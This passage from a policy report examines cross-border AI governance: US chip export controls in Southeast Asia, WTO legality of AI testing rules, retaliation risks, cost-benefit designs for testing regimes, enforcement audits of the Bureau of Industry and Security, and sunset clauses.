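Singapore's response was more qualified. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that use it to get around them, and could help US officials carry out checks. He said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of its chips were in use there. The government also asked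 for "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*.

Singapore had begun investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025, long before the threat. Its home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*. Sharing evidence might have achieved more here than threatening penalties.

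Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil seem to have made no comparable public commitments by early December. It is too early to tell whether the promises from Malaysia and Singapore have reduced diversion.

The threat has side effects even if BIS never carries it out. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, expects companies with Chinese links to face months of delay on new projects, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. He says lenders will wait if nobody can tell them when the chips will arrive. Local operators also need licences that their American competitors do not, so the rule can look like industrial policy.

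BIS has not shown why it chose these five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence, and that being a trading hub does not prove that a government tolerates diversion. Suppose one country handles 100,000 chips and loses track of 2,000, while another handles 5,000 and loses track of 1,000. The first loses more chips, but only 2% of its total, compared with 20% for the second. The first probably needs more inspectors, while the second may deserve a penalty if its government knows of the losses and refuses to investigate.

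A better rule would define toleration by what a government does after a warning. It could give the government 90 days to open an investigation, admit inspectors and stop supplies to the suspected company. The whole country would face penalties only if the government did none of these.

### Penalties and rewards compared

| Measure | What it offers or threatens | Cost to the group | Main weakness |
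|---|---|---|---|
| Trade penalty | Loss of sales to the group | Higher prices, and possible retaliation | Weak against countries that sell the group little |
| Refusal of chips | Less computing power | Lost chip sales | Weak once another country supplies good chips |
| Equivalence decision | Easier entry for the country's AI products | Staff to assess foreign rules | Worth little to a country with no AI to sell |
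| Guaranteed chip access | A reliable supply for local companies | Some risk of diversion | Hard to take back |
| Shared testing | Lower compliance costs | Testers, equipment and secure access | Developers may distrust foreign testers |

An equivalence decision is a formal finding that another country's rules are good enough for its products to enter on easier terms. For the running rule, it should depend on whether the other country's regulator runs comparable tests, can block a release and will share the results. The two laws need not match. China's civil aviation law, which Trager and colleagues cite, accepts foreign crew licences if the standards behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum. An AI group could apply this condition separately to each type of test, accepting a country's cyber results while still repeating its biological tests.

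A decision that covers a whole country can be overturned. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the decision that let companies send personal data to the United States under the Privacy Shield agreement, and more than 5,000 companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers. A group should state beforehand how long products already on sale may remain on the market if it withdraws a decision.

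Chips attract countries that have few AI products to sell. When the Trump administration was preparing to drop the AI Diffusion Rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described chips as leverage for country-to-country deals. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended secure data centres in the Gulf and better access to American AI applications, which might reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). This suggests that American technology can attract even governments that have poor relations with each other, but joining a framework is much easier than blocking the release of a profitable model.

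A group that promises chips should deliver them in stages. If it agrees to supply 50,000 chips in five equal yearly batches, each after an inspection, a country that breaks the agreement after the second batch keeps 20,000 chips but does not receive the other 30,000. That many chips is still enough to train a strong model, so the first batches should go to data centres where inspectors can visit and check who the customers are.

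## Trade law, retaliation and lost customers

A government that blocks chip exports to non-participating countries or bars their AI products may breach its existing trade commitments. The United States, China and the EU all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit how members may restrict trade with one another. Even a lawful rule can provoke retaliation or drive foreign customers to other suppliers.

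### The legal test

The drafter must first decide whether the AI is a good or a service. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods such as chips, cars and phones. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) almost certainly covers hosted models. Nobody has settled which agreement covers downloaded model weights.

WTO members owe equal treatment to foreign goods in general, but to foreign services only in sectors they have listed. Governments wrote many of those lists in the 1990s, without chatbots in mind. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges held that a broadly worded entry in the US list had opened the market to online gambling, so a ban on remote betting amounted to an illegal quota of zero. A ban on foreign hosted AI models could be illegal for the same reason.

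The drafter then compares how the rule treats suppliers. The rule may not favour home products over competing foreign ones, or one member's products over another's. Bans on importing or exporting goods are also generally illegal. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) warns that chip export controls could violate the non-discrimination rules. Government purchasing is largely exempt from these rules. A separate agreement opens government contracts to companies from countries that sign it, but China has not signed, so a procurement ban like the US order against DeepSeek carries little legal risk.

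A law that sets compulsory requirements for a good may also be a "technical regulation" under WTO rules. The WTO's agreement on these regulations does not cover services, so a duty to test the model inside a car would probably count, but a duty to test a hosted model would not. A technical regulation must not restrict trade more than its purpose requires, and other WTO members can normally comment on the draft.

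A rule that breaks these obligations can still be lawful under an exception. Article XX of the GATT, reproduced in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, among other aims, and Article XIV of the GATS is similar. But a country may not use the exception for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as a disguised restriction on trade.

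These defences have almost never succeeded in over 30 years, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden's Clean Energy Law*. In January 2026 a WTO panel rejected the US claim that extra tax credits for clean-energy projects built with American steel and components protected public morals. As ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* points out, the law's legislative record described its aim as industrial competitiveness. Legislators who promise voters that an AI safety test will help the country's AI companies would make the test harder to defend for the same reason.

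### How the United States repaired its shrimp ban

The most useful precedent for the running rule is a dispute over shrimp imports. Under a 1989 law, the United States refused shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. In practice, a country had to require devices that let turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban, and the United States lost the case in 1998.

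According to *Understanding the WTO*, the organisation's own guide, the United States lost the shrimp-turtle case because it discriminated between members, not because its law concerned fishing methods abroad. It had given Caribbean countries money, technical help and more time to adapt, but had not done the same for the four Asian countries that brought the case. It had also insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and it turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used a turtle excluder device.

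The United States kept the ban but applied it differently. It accepted programmes "comparable in effectiveness" to its own and began negotiating with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in October 2001. The judges allowed the ban to continue, even without an agreement, as long as the United States made "ongoing serious good faith efforts" to reach one, IATP reported.

For the running rule, this means giving a Chinese developer the same notice, technical help and time as a British one. The government should accept a different test if it is as good at finding the danger, and should offer talks to every country whose developers the rule affects. The legal scholar Howse also examines whether to certify whole countries or individual shipments. Here a single model is equivalent to a shipment, so a tested model should be able to enter even if its developer's government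 rejects the rule.

### How far security excuses a ban

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and supplies for a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". According to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, the GATS has an equivalent in Article XIV bis.

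The United States argues that each country alone decides whether it meets these conditions. The panel report WTO (2019) rejected that reading in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, found that one did, and ruled for Russia. In December 2022, other panels ruled against US steel and aluminium tariffs and US labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, because they did not find the tensions serious enough to be an emergency.

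Under these rulings, a ban on Country X's models in military systems would be fairly safe, but a ban that also covered bakeries would have to be justified by an emergency. Claiming one would be awkward for a government whose president had just called the other country's leader a friend, as Trump did with Xi in November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The United States wants to change the exception so that nobody can review its use. *Into the Void* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, objects that this would protect industrial policies that most poorer countries could not use themselves.

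### The two versions of the running rule

| Legal step | "No models from Country X" | "No untested models" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Discriminates openly between members | Neutral as written, but not if foreign developers wait longer or pay more for tests |
| Technical regulation | Probably not, because it names an origin instead of a product requirement | Probably, for goods with AI inside |
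| Protection of human life | Weak, because it also bars harmless models from X | Fairly strong, if the tests are relevant and other countries' equivalent tests count |
| Security exception | Strong for military systems, weak for ordinary ones | A possible fallback |

The conduct-based version is easier to defend, but a country could still lose the case if its regulator applied the law carelessly. If domestic developers got test results in two weeks and foreign developers waited six months, a panel would look at the waiting times as well as the law's wording.

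Winning a case at the WTO may achieve little, though. Its appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, so a losing country can appeal and leave the case unresolved. ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* reports that the panel in the tax-credit case recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by 1 October 2026. The United States appealed instead, which took the ruling off the agenda for adoption, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. That left China with no way to get authorisation to retaliate.

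Not every country can avoid a binding decision this way. The EU and China, but not the United States, belong to a group that has agreed to use arbitration for appeals. If China challenged an EU ban on Chinese AI models, the case could therefore end in a binding decision.

### American threats over European rules

A country can retaliate without waiting for a WTO ruling. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce, including services, and respond with tariffs.

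On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and limiting what app developers could tell customers. The next day President Trump said he would start a Section 301 investigation immediately and expected to impose high tariffs. In June he had threatened a 100% tariff on French wine over France's tax on digital services. Yan Guangpu, a trade adviser quoted in 冯 (2026), *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是"301调查"*, warns that such tariffs often hit exporters with no connection to technology.

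The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024. An extra 1% tariff on that trade would come to €5.3 billion a year, about six times the Google fine. A regulator considering a fine against a technology company therefore also has to consider carmakers, winegrowers and other exporters that retaliatory tariffs could hit.

Four months later, the investigation had apparently not begun. SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토* says Politico reported on 22 November that US officials were preparing investigations of EU, South Korean and Australian digital rules. On 28 November a Townhall column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), still urged Trump to formally open an investigation.

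The threats may have worked anyway. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* relays a Financial Times report that they had influenced the Commission's handling of American companies for 18 months. One official said the Commission avoided unnecessary provocations over technology. Anthony Whelan, its top competition official, denied that the threats stopped it from opening investigations. Both accounts could be true if the Commission still opens cases but chooses smaller penalties. None of these disputes concerned a safety test, but the running rule would apply to many of the same companies.

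### Chinese replies and mineral controls

China has responded to American AI restrictions mostly with statements. On 20 October 2026, its commerce ministry demanded that the United States revoke the DeepSeek order and promised "all necessary measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. The ministry also proposed discussing the dispute in the two countries' AI dialogue. On 17 November, it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with its new chip rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China seems to have taken no specific measure in response to either the order or the rule by early December.

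A week after the second threat, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January 2027. The history of that ban is a reason to take the threats seriously:

- In December 2024, China banned the exports in what observers widely saw as retaliation for wider US chip controls.
- In April 2025, it restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals used in products such as motors and magnets, as a dispute over tariffs escalated.
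- In October 2025, it broadened the rare-earth controls.
- In November 2025, it suspended many of these measures for a year under a trade truce.

China has suspended only part of its export controls on critical minerals. The analyst Bonnie Glaser told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and may not supply the US military. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

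China also has reasons to hold back. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing needed to prevent further US export controls and that reimposing its own controls on rare earths would wreck the truce. A smaller country could not count on the same restraint from China, because it has less to offer in return.

### Listing a country's own dependencies

Before a government adopts the running rule, it should list what the affected countries could stop selling to it or buying from it. It can start with each supplier's market share. In 2025, China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of the natural graphite and 36% of the mined antimony, according to US estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser put China's share of rare-earth refining at about 90%.

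But a large share does little harm if the country has ample stocks or can quickly find another supplier. A better measure is

expected loss = chance of retaliation × monthly loss × uncovered months.

The uncovered months are the time needed to find another supplier or buyer, minus the time that stocks will last. In this invented example, losses are in millions of dollars:

| Dependency | Monthly loss | Uncovered months | Loss if it happens | Chance | Expected loss |
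|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported gallium | 20 | 18 | 360 | 20% | 72 |
| Imported AI chips | 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 5% | 75 |
| Foreign cloud services | 400 | 12 | 4,800 | 1% | 48 |
| Wine exports | 50 | 12 | 600 | 30% | 180 |

Wine has the highest expected loss, although it has nothing to do with AI. Losing foreign cloud services is the least likely event but would do by far the most damage, so the government should also identify which losses it could not survive. Buying another six months' supply of gallium would cut the possible gallium loss from $360 million to $240 million and the expected loss by $24 million. The purchase is worthwhile if storage and financing cost less than $24 million, and it will be cheaper before the government announces the rule.

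The list should include indirect dependencies, such as Japanese components that contain Chinese minerals. The probabilities are guesses, but officials can double or halve them to see whether the ranking changes.

### Whether denied customers leave

Besides facing retaliation from other governments, a country can lose foreign customers one by one, and a trade truce will not bring them back. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June 2026 order against Anthropic damaged trust in a way that will be hard to repair, because it showed foreign businesses that their access to American AI could end overnight.

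Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence includes three announcements made soon after the order, which they say were no coincidence. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Frontier models take longer than a few days to train, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of these models. The announcements show that rivals saw a chance to win customers, but they don't show whether any customers switched.

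The usage data are also inconclusive. Chinese open-weight models have about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, but four months before the order, most new adaptations of open models were already based on Chinese ones. The think tank ITIF cites a RAND study that found Chinese language models' global market share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Chinese models had evidently been gaining customers through price and quality long before the order.

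OpenRouter also counts text processed, not money or customers. If the other 39% of usage went to closed models at ten times the price, Chinese models' share of spending would be about 14% (61 ÷ (61 + 390)). The figures exclude companies that buy directly from a developer or through a large cloud provider.

A better test would compare Anthropic's foreign business customers with its American ones in the months before and after June. Both groups lost the models, but only the foreign group had reason to fear another ban based on nationality. If foreign spending fell by 10% and American spending by 4%, the extra six points would be a rough estimate of the spending lost to reduced trust. The comparison should use spending rather than customer numbers, because a cautious customer might keep its account but move a fifth of its work to a second supplier.

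An older American export control suggests that the fear of losing customers is reasonable. In 1999 the United States began to regulate commercial satellites as weapons. A European manufacturer responded by advertising satellites free of American parts, and US companies lost market share. Competition from Europe was growing anyway, so the control was probably not the only cause. The United States relaxed the rule in 2014.

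Denying foreign customers access to a model can still be worth the lost sales. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Suppose a denial costs developers $3 billion in foreign sales and makes an attack that would cost $100 billion five percentage points less likely while defenders repair their systems. It then prevents an expected $5 billion of damage. If attackers can download a nearly equal model and the reduction is only one point, the benefit falls to $1 billion, less than the lost sales. The loss of trust is a strong argument against sudden denials that cover everyone abroad, but a much weaker one against a narrow denial with published criteria.

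### Do allies' rules help China?

American technology companies and their supporters make a related complaint about allied governments' digital rules. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* argues that these rules use up engineers and money that Western companies need to compete with China. It says Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, the work of 355 people for a year, on complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. That law's strictest duties apply to five American companies but only one Chinese service. American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the EU's privacy law. Technology companies are among ITIF's funders.

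The 355 people were about 0.5% of Meta's workforce, so the burden is real but smaller than it sounds. American companies receive most of the fines partly because they run most of Europe's largest online platforms. ITIF also reports that Chinese models gained most in developing countries, where European rules mostly do not apply. It claims that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home, but it ignores the security assessments and filings that Graylin and Rosenwasser describe.

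The argument would be much stronger if the running rule were badly drafted and covered only hosted models. An American company would then have to pay for tests and wait for the results, while a Chinese competitor could publish untested weights for the same customers. This would push businesses from tested models towards untested ones. Requiring proof of testing from anyone who hosts or sells a model, including one built on free weights, removes most of the competitor's advantage.

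## Choosing a combination and checking that it works

Even a well-drafted testing duty does not stop private copies or foreign attackers, so a government that adopts the running rule needs other measures too. Officials can choose them in six steps:

1. Name the harm precisely enough to count it, such as "attacks on hospitals that used a model's help".
2. Estimate how much of the harm arrives by each of the five routes.
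3. List what the country controls: chips, developers, a market that developers want, data centres, or none of these.
4. For each route, choose the measure that prevents a unit of harm at the lowest cost, including costs to users and exporters. Stop when the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevents.
5. Test the whole combination against the four scenarios.
6. Before anything takes effect, set review dates and decide which readings would change each measure.

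Step 4 is easy to get wrong because measures overlap. If a hosting ban and a payment block would each stop half the use of an untested model, together they would still leave at least a quarter of it, and more if the same determined users evade both.

The two designs below use illustrative figures for harm, staff and costs, except for the cost of an official, which is based on BIS funding. According to *Export Controls* (2025) by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, that funding grew by $97 million, or 104%, between 2013 and 2024. This implies about $190 million for 585 posts, or $325,000 each. New posts may cost more. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), BIS later asked for another $132 million, partly to hire almost 200 agents and 18 export control officers. Because the request also covered other things,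 each of these posts would cost at most about $600,000.

### A country with chips and developers

Suppose a country supplies most advanced chips and hosts six frontier developers. Without the running rule, dangerous models would cause it 140 units of harm a year, 100 from its own developers' models and 40 from foreign developers' models.

| Start | Duty or measure | Main route addressed |
|---|---|---|
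| Month 0 | Licences to send untested frontier weights abroad, and incident reports within 72 hours | Developers move abroad |
| Months 0–12 | Money for software repair, DNA screening, and early access for defenders | Harm arrives with no import |
| Month 12 | Tests before release for anyone who trains or offers a frontier model in the country, and proof of testing from hosts and sellers | Foreign hosted models, weights and products |
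| Month 18 | Large chip allocations only for customers that agree to test their models | Developers move abroad |
| Month 24 | Shared testing and equivalence decisions for other countries | Harm arrives with no import |

The control on weights has to take effect on the day the government publishes it, or developers could send the weights abroad first. The US Commerce Department likewise made its 2022 chip rules enforceable before the comment period ended to prevent stockpiling, according to GAO. The chip condition comes later because it needs trained licensing staff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) describes how licensing delays and staff departures at BIS threatened even the president's plan to sell more chips.

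If leakage is 0.5 with the testing duty alone, and 60% of the displaced harm returns, the country would still suffer 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 40 = 70 units of harm. Adding the control on weights lowers leakage to 0.4. Adding the chip condition lowers it to 0.3 and cuts harm from existing foreign models from 40 units to 34, so the total falls to 100 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 34 = 52. If protection at home prevents a third of that, about 35 units remain, 75% less than the initial 140.

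The government needs about 200 staff: 60 testers, 50 licensing officers, 50 inspectors, and 40 lawyers and incident analysts. These staff need test results, notices of large training runs, chip locations, data centres' customer records, and incident reports.

Existing inspectors could not easily take on the extra work. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS made 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal 2025, about 88% of them by officers at US embassies and consulates. If those officers are the dozen or so overseas agents reported in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), each made about 135 checks that year, which leaves little time to read a data centre's customer records. If an inspector can audit 12 data centres a year, auditing 300 foreign sites annually would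 take 25 inspectors.

| Yearly cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Staff | 65 |
| Computing power for tests | 40 |
| Software repair and DNA screening | 160 |
| Developers' own testing | 300 |
| Lost chip sales | 500 |
| Total | 1,065 |

The chip condition prevents only 8 of the 105 units but accounts for almost half the cost. Each of those 8 units costs about $62 million to prevent, compared with about $6 million for each of the others. The government should therefore limit the condition to allocations large enough for frontier training, so that fewer sales are lost. The government could still justify a broader condition if it feared a rare disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, that these yearly averages leave out.

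A single open-weight release can also do damage that the averages don't show. Before the measures, defenders need 12 months to prepare for a new cyber capability and the diffusion lag is five months, so they are exposed for seven. Early access saves one month of preparation and faster installation saves three, which reduces preparation to eight months. The controls add two months to the lag, so the exposed period falls to 8 − 5 − 2 = 1 month. If the lag shrinks to three months and the controls add nothing, the exposed period is five months. The country also remains at risk from stolen weights, dangers that its tests miss, and foreign developers that can train on their own country's chips.

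### A large market without chips

Now suppose a large importing country has few developers and no control over chips. Foreign models cause it 200 units of harm a year. Of these, 80 come through hosted services, 50 through downloaded weights and products built on them, and 70 from attackers abroad.

The country can require tests from any developer that offers a frontier model to its residents, and exclude all products from any developer that refuses. Anyone who hosts or sells a foreign model's weights must show that the model passed. The regulator tests the ten most widely used open-weight models itself and accepts equivalent foreign results for the rest. It also needs authority to act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies they examined had that authority, but argue that governments can close such domestic gaps without waiting for an international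 agreement.

Leakage does more damage here than in the chip-supplying country, because people who switch to another untested model still live in the importing country and all the harm from their use stays there. With leakage of 0.4 for hosted services, the rule prevents 80 × (1 − 0.4) = 48 units of harm. With leakage of 0.6 for weights and products, it prevents another 20. It doesn't reduce the 70 units from foreign attackers, so 132 remain. Protection at home prevents a third of those, leaving 88.

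| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair and DNA screening | $110 million | 67 units | $1.6 million |
| Running rule, added afterwards | $389 million | 45 units | $8.6 million |

The rule costs $39 million for 120 staff, $50 million for testing the ten open-weight models and $300 million for developers and businesses. If a unit of harm costs the country $5 million, the country should pay for the protection and not adopt the rule. But if protection prevents only a tenth of the harm, it costs $5.5 million per unit of harm prevented and the rule costs $6.4 million, so both cost more than the harm they prevent.

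Protection, incident reporting and a procurement ban should start in the first six months. If the government goes ahead with the rule, the duties on hosts and sellers could follow in month 12, once the regulator has published its first test results. Duties on hosted services could start in month 18, with the same notice for every foreign developer. The staff would include 40 testers, 40 inspectors, and 40 lawyers, analysts and liaison officers. They would need download counts, file hashes, business surveys and incident reports.

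The country cannot delay the spread of a capability. If it reduces installation time by three months, its exposed period is 9 − 5 = 4 months. If the United States is outside the rule, the lag is zero instead of five months, so the exposed period is nine months. Attacks from abroad are the largest remaining risk, at about 47 of the 88 units.

### A small state

A state of two million people has little leverage over developers and cannot afford to test frontier models itself. It can still give other countries' test results legal effect, for example by barring its public bodies and regulated businesses from using any model that has failed tests in two participating countries. A dozen officials, costing about $4 million a year, could maintain the list of barred models, collect incident reports and take part in a shared testing programme.

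The state should spend most of the money on automatic updates, backups and DNA screening. If hospitals install software fixes in two months instead of six, they are exposed for three months instead of seven, whatever other countries do. The state should also save copies of any open-weight models that its public services depend on, and keep a second supplier for any hosted models.

### Testing the designs against the scenarios

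| Scenario | Country with chips and developers | Large importing market |
|---|---|---|
| Two technology blocs | The chip condition does little against the rival bloc | Needs evidence from developers in both blocs |
| Coalition without one major power | Needs checks on weights from outside the coalition | Needs temporary exemptions if the US is outside and businesses depend on its models |
| Many local regimes with strong open-weight models | Controls add little delay | Limits on hosted services mostly move users to free weights |
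| Partial US-China bargain | Must watch data centres elsewhere and developers just below the frontier | Can use the two powers' results, with extra tests for local risks |

Software repair, DNA screening and incident reporting are useful in all four scenarios. The chip condition works mainly in the partial bargain and in a coalition without China, so a government should review it more often than the others.

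### What to measure

The government should start collecting these figures a year before the running rule takes effect. The triggers are illustrative.

| Indicator | Reading that should tighten a measure | Reading that should loosen or end one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of home businesses using untested foreign models | Above 15% for two quarters: inspect more hosts and sellers | Under 5% for a year: replace routine inspections with spot checks |
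| Diffusion lag for the restricted capability | Down two months in a year: speed up repairs and look for copying or diverted chips | An equally capable model is free to download: end the denial of hosted access |
| A third country's data-centre power use, as a share of what its chip imports imply | Under 70% six months after delivery: inspect. Under 50%, with no local investigation within 90 days: stop new licences | Between 90% and 110% for a year: approve licences faster |
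| Share of home developers' frontier training done in non-participating countries | Above 20%: tighten licences for weights and chips going there | Rising while test results take over 60 days: simplify the tests |
| Share of serious incidents traced to non-participating countries | Over half of at least 20 traced incidents in a year: spend more on protection and offers to those countries | Under a tenth for two years: end trade penalties on those countries |

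Suppose an H100 draws an average of 1 kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking. A country that imported 100,000 of them should then use about 100 megawatts to run them. If its data centres report 60 megawatts, up to 40,000 chips may be idle, in storage or in another country. Inspectors have to find out which, because some chips may be waiting for a new data centre to be connected to the grid, which often takes months. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose both chip imports and power use would supply the data for this comparison.

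Officials should measure developers' moves by how much computing power they relocate rather than by changes in their legal addresses. The minimum of 20 incidents prevents a government from changing policy based on too few cases, such as when three of four attacks came from the same place.

Penalty totals and smuggling estimates would make bad triggers. BIS reported about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, but $95 million of that came from one company, Cadence. Penalties can also rise either because there is more smuggling or because investigators catch more of it. Estimates of smuggling are so rough that it could double and still fall within the estimated range. Epoch AI put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip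 smuggling*.

### Separating a measure from the trend

A number might have fallen without the rule, so officials should compare the country with a similar one that has no such rule. Suppose the share of businesses using untested models falls from 30% to 18% at home, and from 25% to 20% in the other country. The rule's estimated effect is 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. This assumes that the share would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the rule, which officials can check against the year of figures from before it began. Officials could get another comparison by applying the rule to banks six months before hospitals.

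To estimate how much a control adds to the diffusion lag, officials can compare the lag for the restricted capability with the lag for one that no control targets. If the lag for cyberattacks grows from five months to seven while the lag for translation grows from four to five, the control on cyber models may have added one month. This method cannot measure the effect of chip controls, because they slow the spread of both capabilities.

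Incident counts need a different correction because they rise when reporting becomes compulsory. A fixed group of hospitals that already reported incidents before the law would give a fairer comparison.

A government should choose these comparisons before it sees the results. Bureaucracy Times points out that BIS did not specify how it would measure the success of its November 2026 chip rule.

### Auditing the enforcers

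If an indicator gets worse, the measure may be badly designed or nobody may be enforcing it. In American reviews of export controls, the problem is often enforcement. In December 2024, a Senate subcommittee reported that BIS lacked the resources to enforce its controls and relied too heavily on chip makers' voluntary compliance, according to Fortune (2024). GAO found that 9% of the bureau's posts were vacant in late 2024 and that its last full workforce plan dated from 2016.

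Auditors have judged licensing more favourably. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) concluded that licence reviews made technology less likely to reach China's military, though BIS needed to do more about unauthorised releases. But GAO found that the other departments reviewing licences lacked easy access to all the relevant information, and that BIS sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them.

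Checks after shipment had more serious problems. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, out of 9.35 million exports. Most exports are presumably ordinary goods, so the small share checked matters less than the poor follow-up. The audit found that 99 of the checks were still open and officers had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on a watch list. The bureau's managers learned of the overdue checks from the auditors, partly because its database could not send reminders. An audit a month earlier of controls on Russia and Belarus had found similar weaknesses in follow-up.

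Senior officials may also block enforcement. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, unnamed insiders said that interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others had stalled dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips. Lutnick's spokesman called any such claim "completely false". The department's inspector general had opened an evaluation of chip oversight on 20 November 2026. On 2 December, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked for it to cover Lutnick's actions too, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026). No investigation has yet settled the matter, but an auditor that answers to the legislature would be better placed to do so than one inside the department.

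Megaspeed's case shows why enforcement decisions need deadlines. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. A law could require a written decision within 90 days of a site visit, even if the decision is to do nothing.

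Under the running rule, the auditor should report every year on vacancies, waiting times, overdue checks and the time from a warning sign to a decision. It should also count how many people are actually doing the work. RedState relays a report in The Atlantic that three or four BIS agents at a time were guarding Lutnick instead of investigating. If more than 5% of checks are overdue, the agency should have to clear the overdue ones before it takes on new licensing duties. The comparable figure in the China audit was 15%.

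### End dates

A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Export controls sometimes contain one. For example, a provision in the October 2023 chip rule ran only until 1 January 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). A dated suspension brings a measure back on a fixed date unless somebody extends the suspension. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended for one year a rule that applied controls to affiliates of certain listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A legislator therefore has to decide what should happen if the government does nothing.

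A rule without an end date can remain law after regulators stop enforcing it. BIS took 18 months to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule after deciding not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the rule remained legally in effect in the meantime, so companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it.

Besides the 60-day limit on orders denying hosted access, the chip condition could expire after two years and the testing duty after five. Incident reporting and DNA screening need no end date, because they remain useful after a capability has spread. Renewing a measure should require the government to publish the indicators and the latest audit, and the legislature to vote.

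If a control has an end date, a smuggler can wait for it to expire, and a divided legislature may let a useful control lapse by accident. The law could allow a single six-month extension without a vote. If an indicator reaches a trigger for ending a measure, the government should have 30 days to repeal the measure or publish its reasons for keeping it, whatever the measure's end date.
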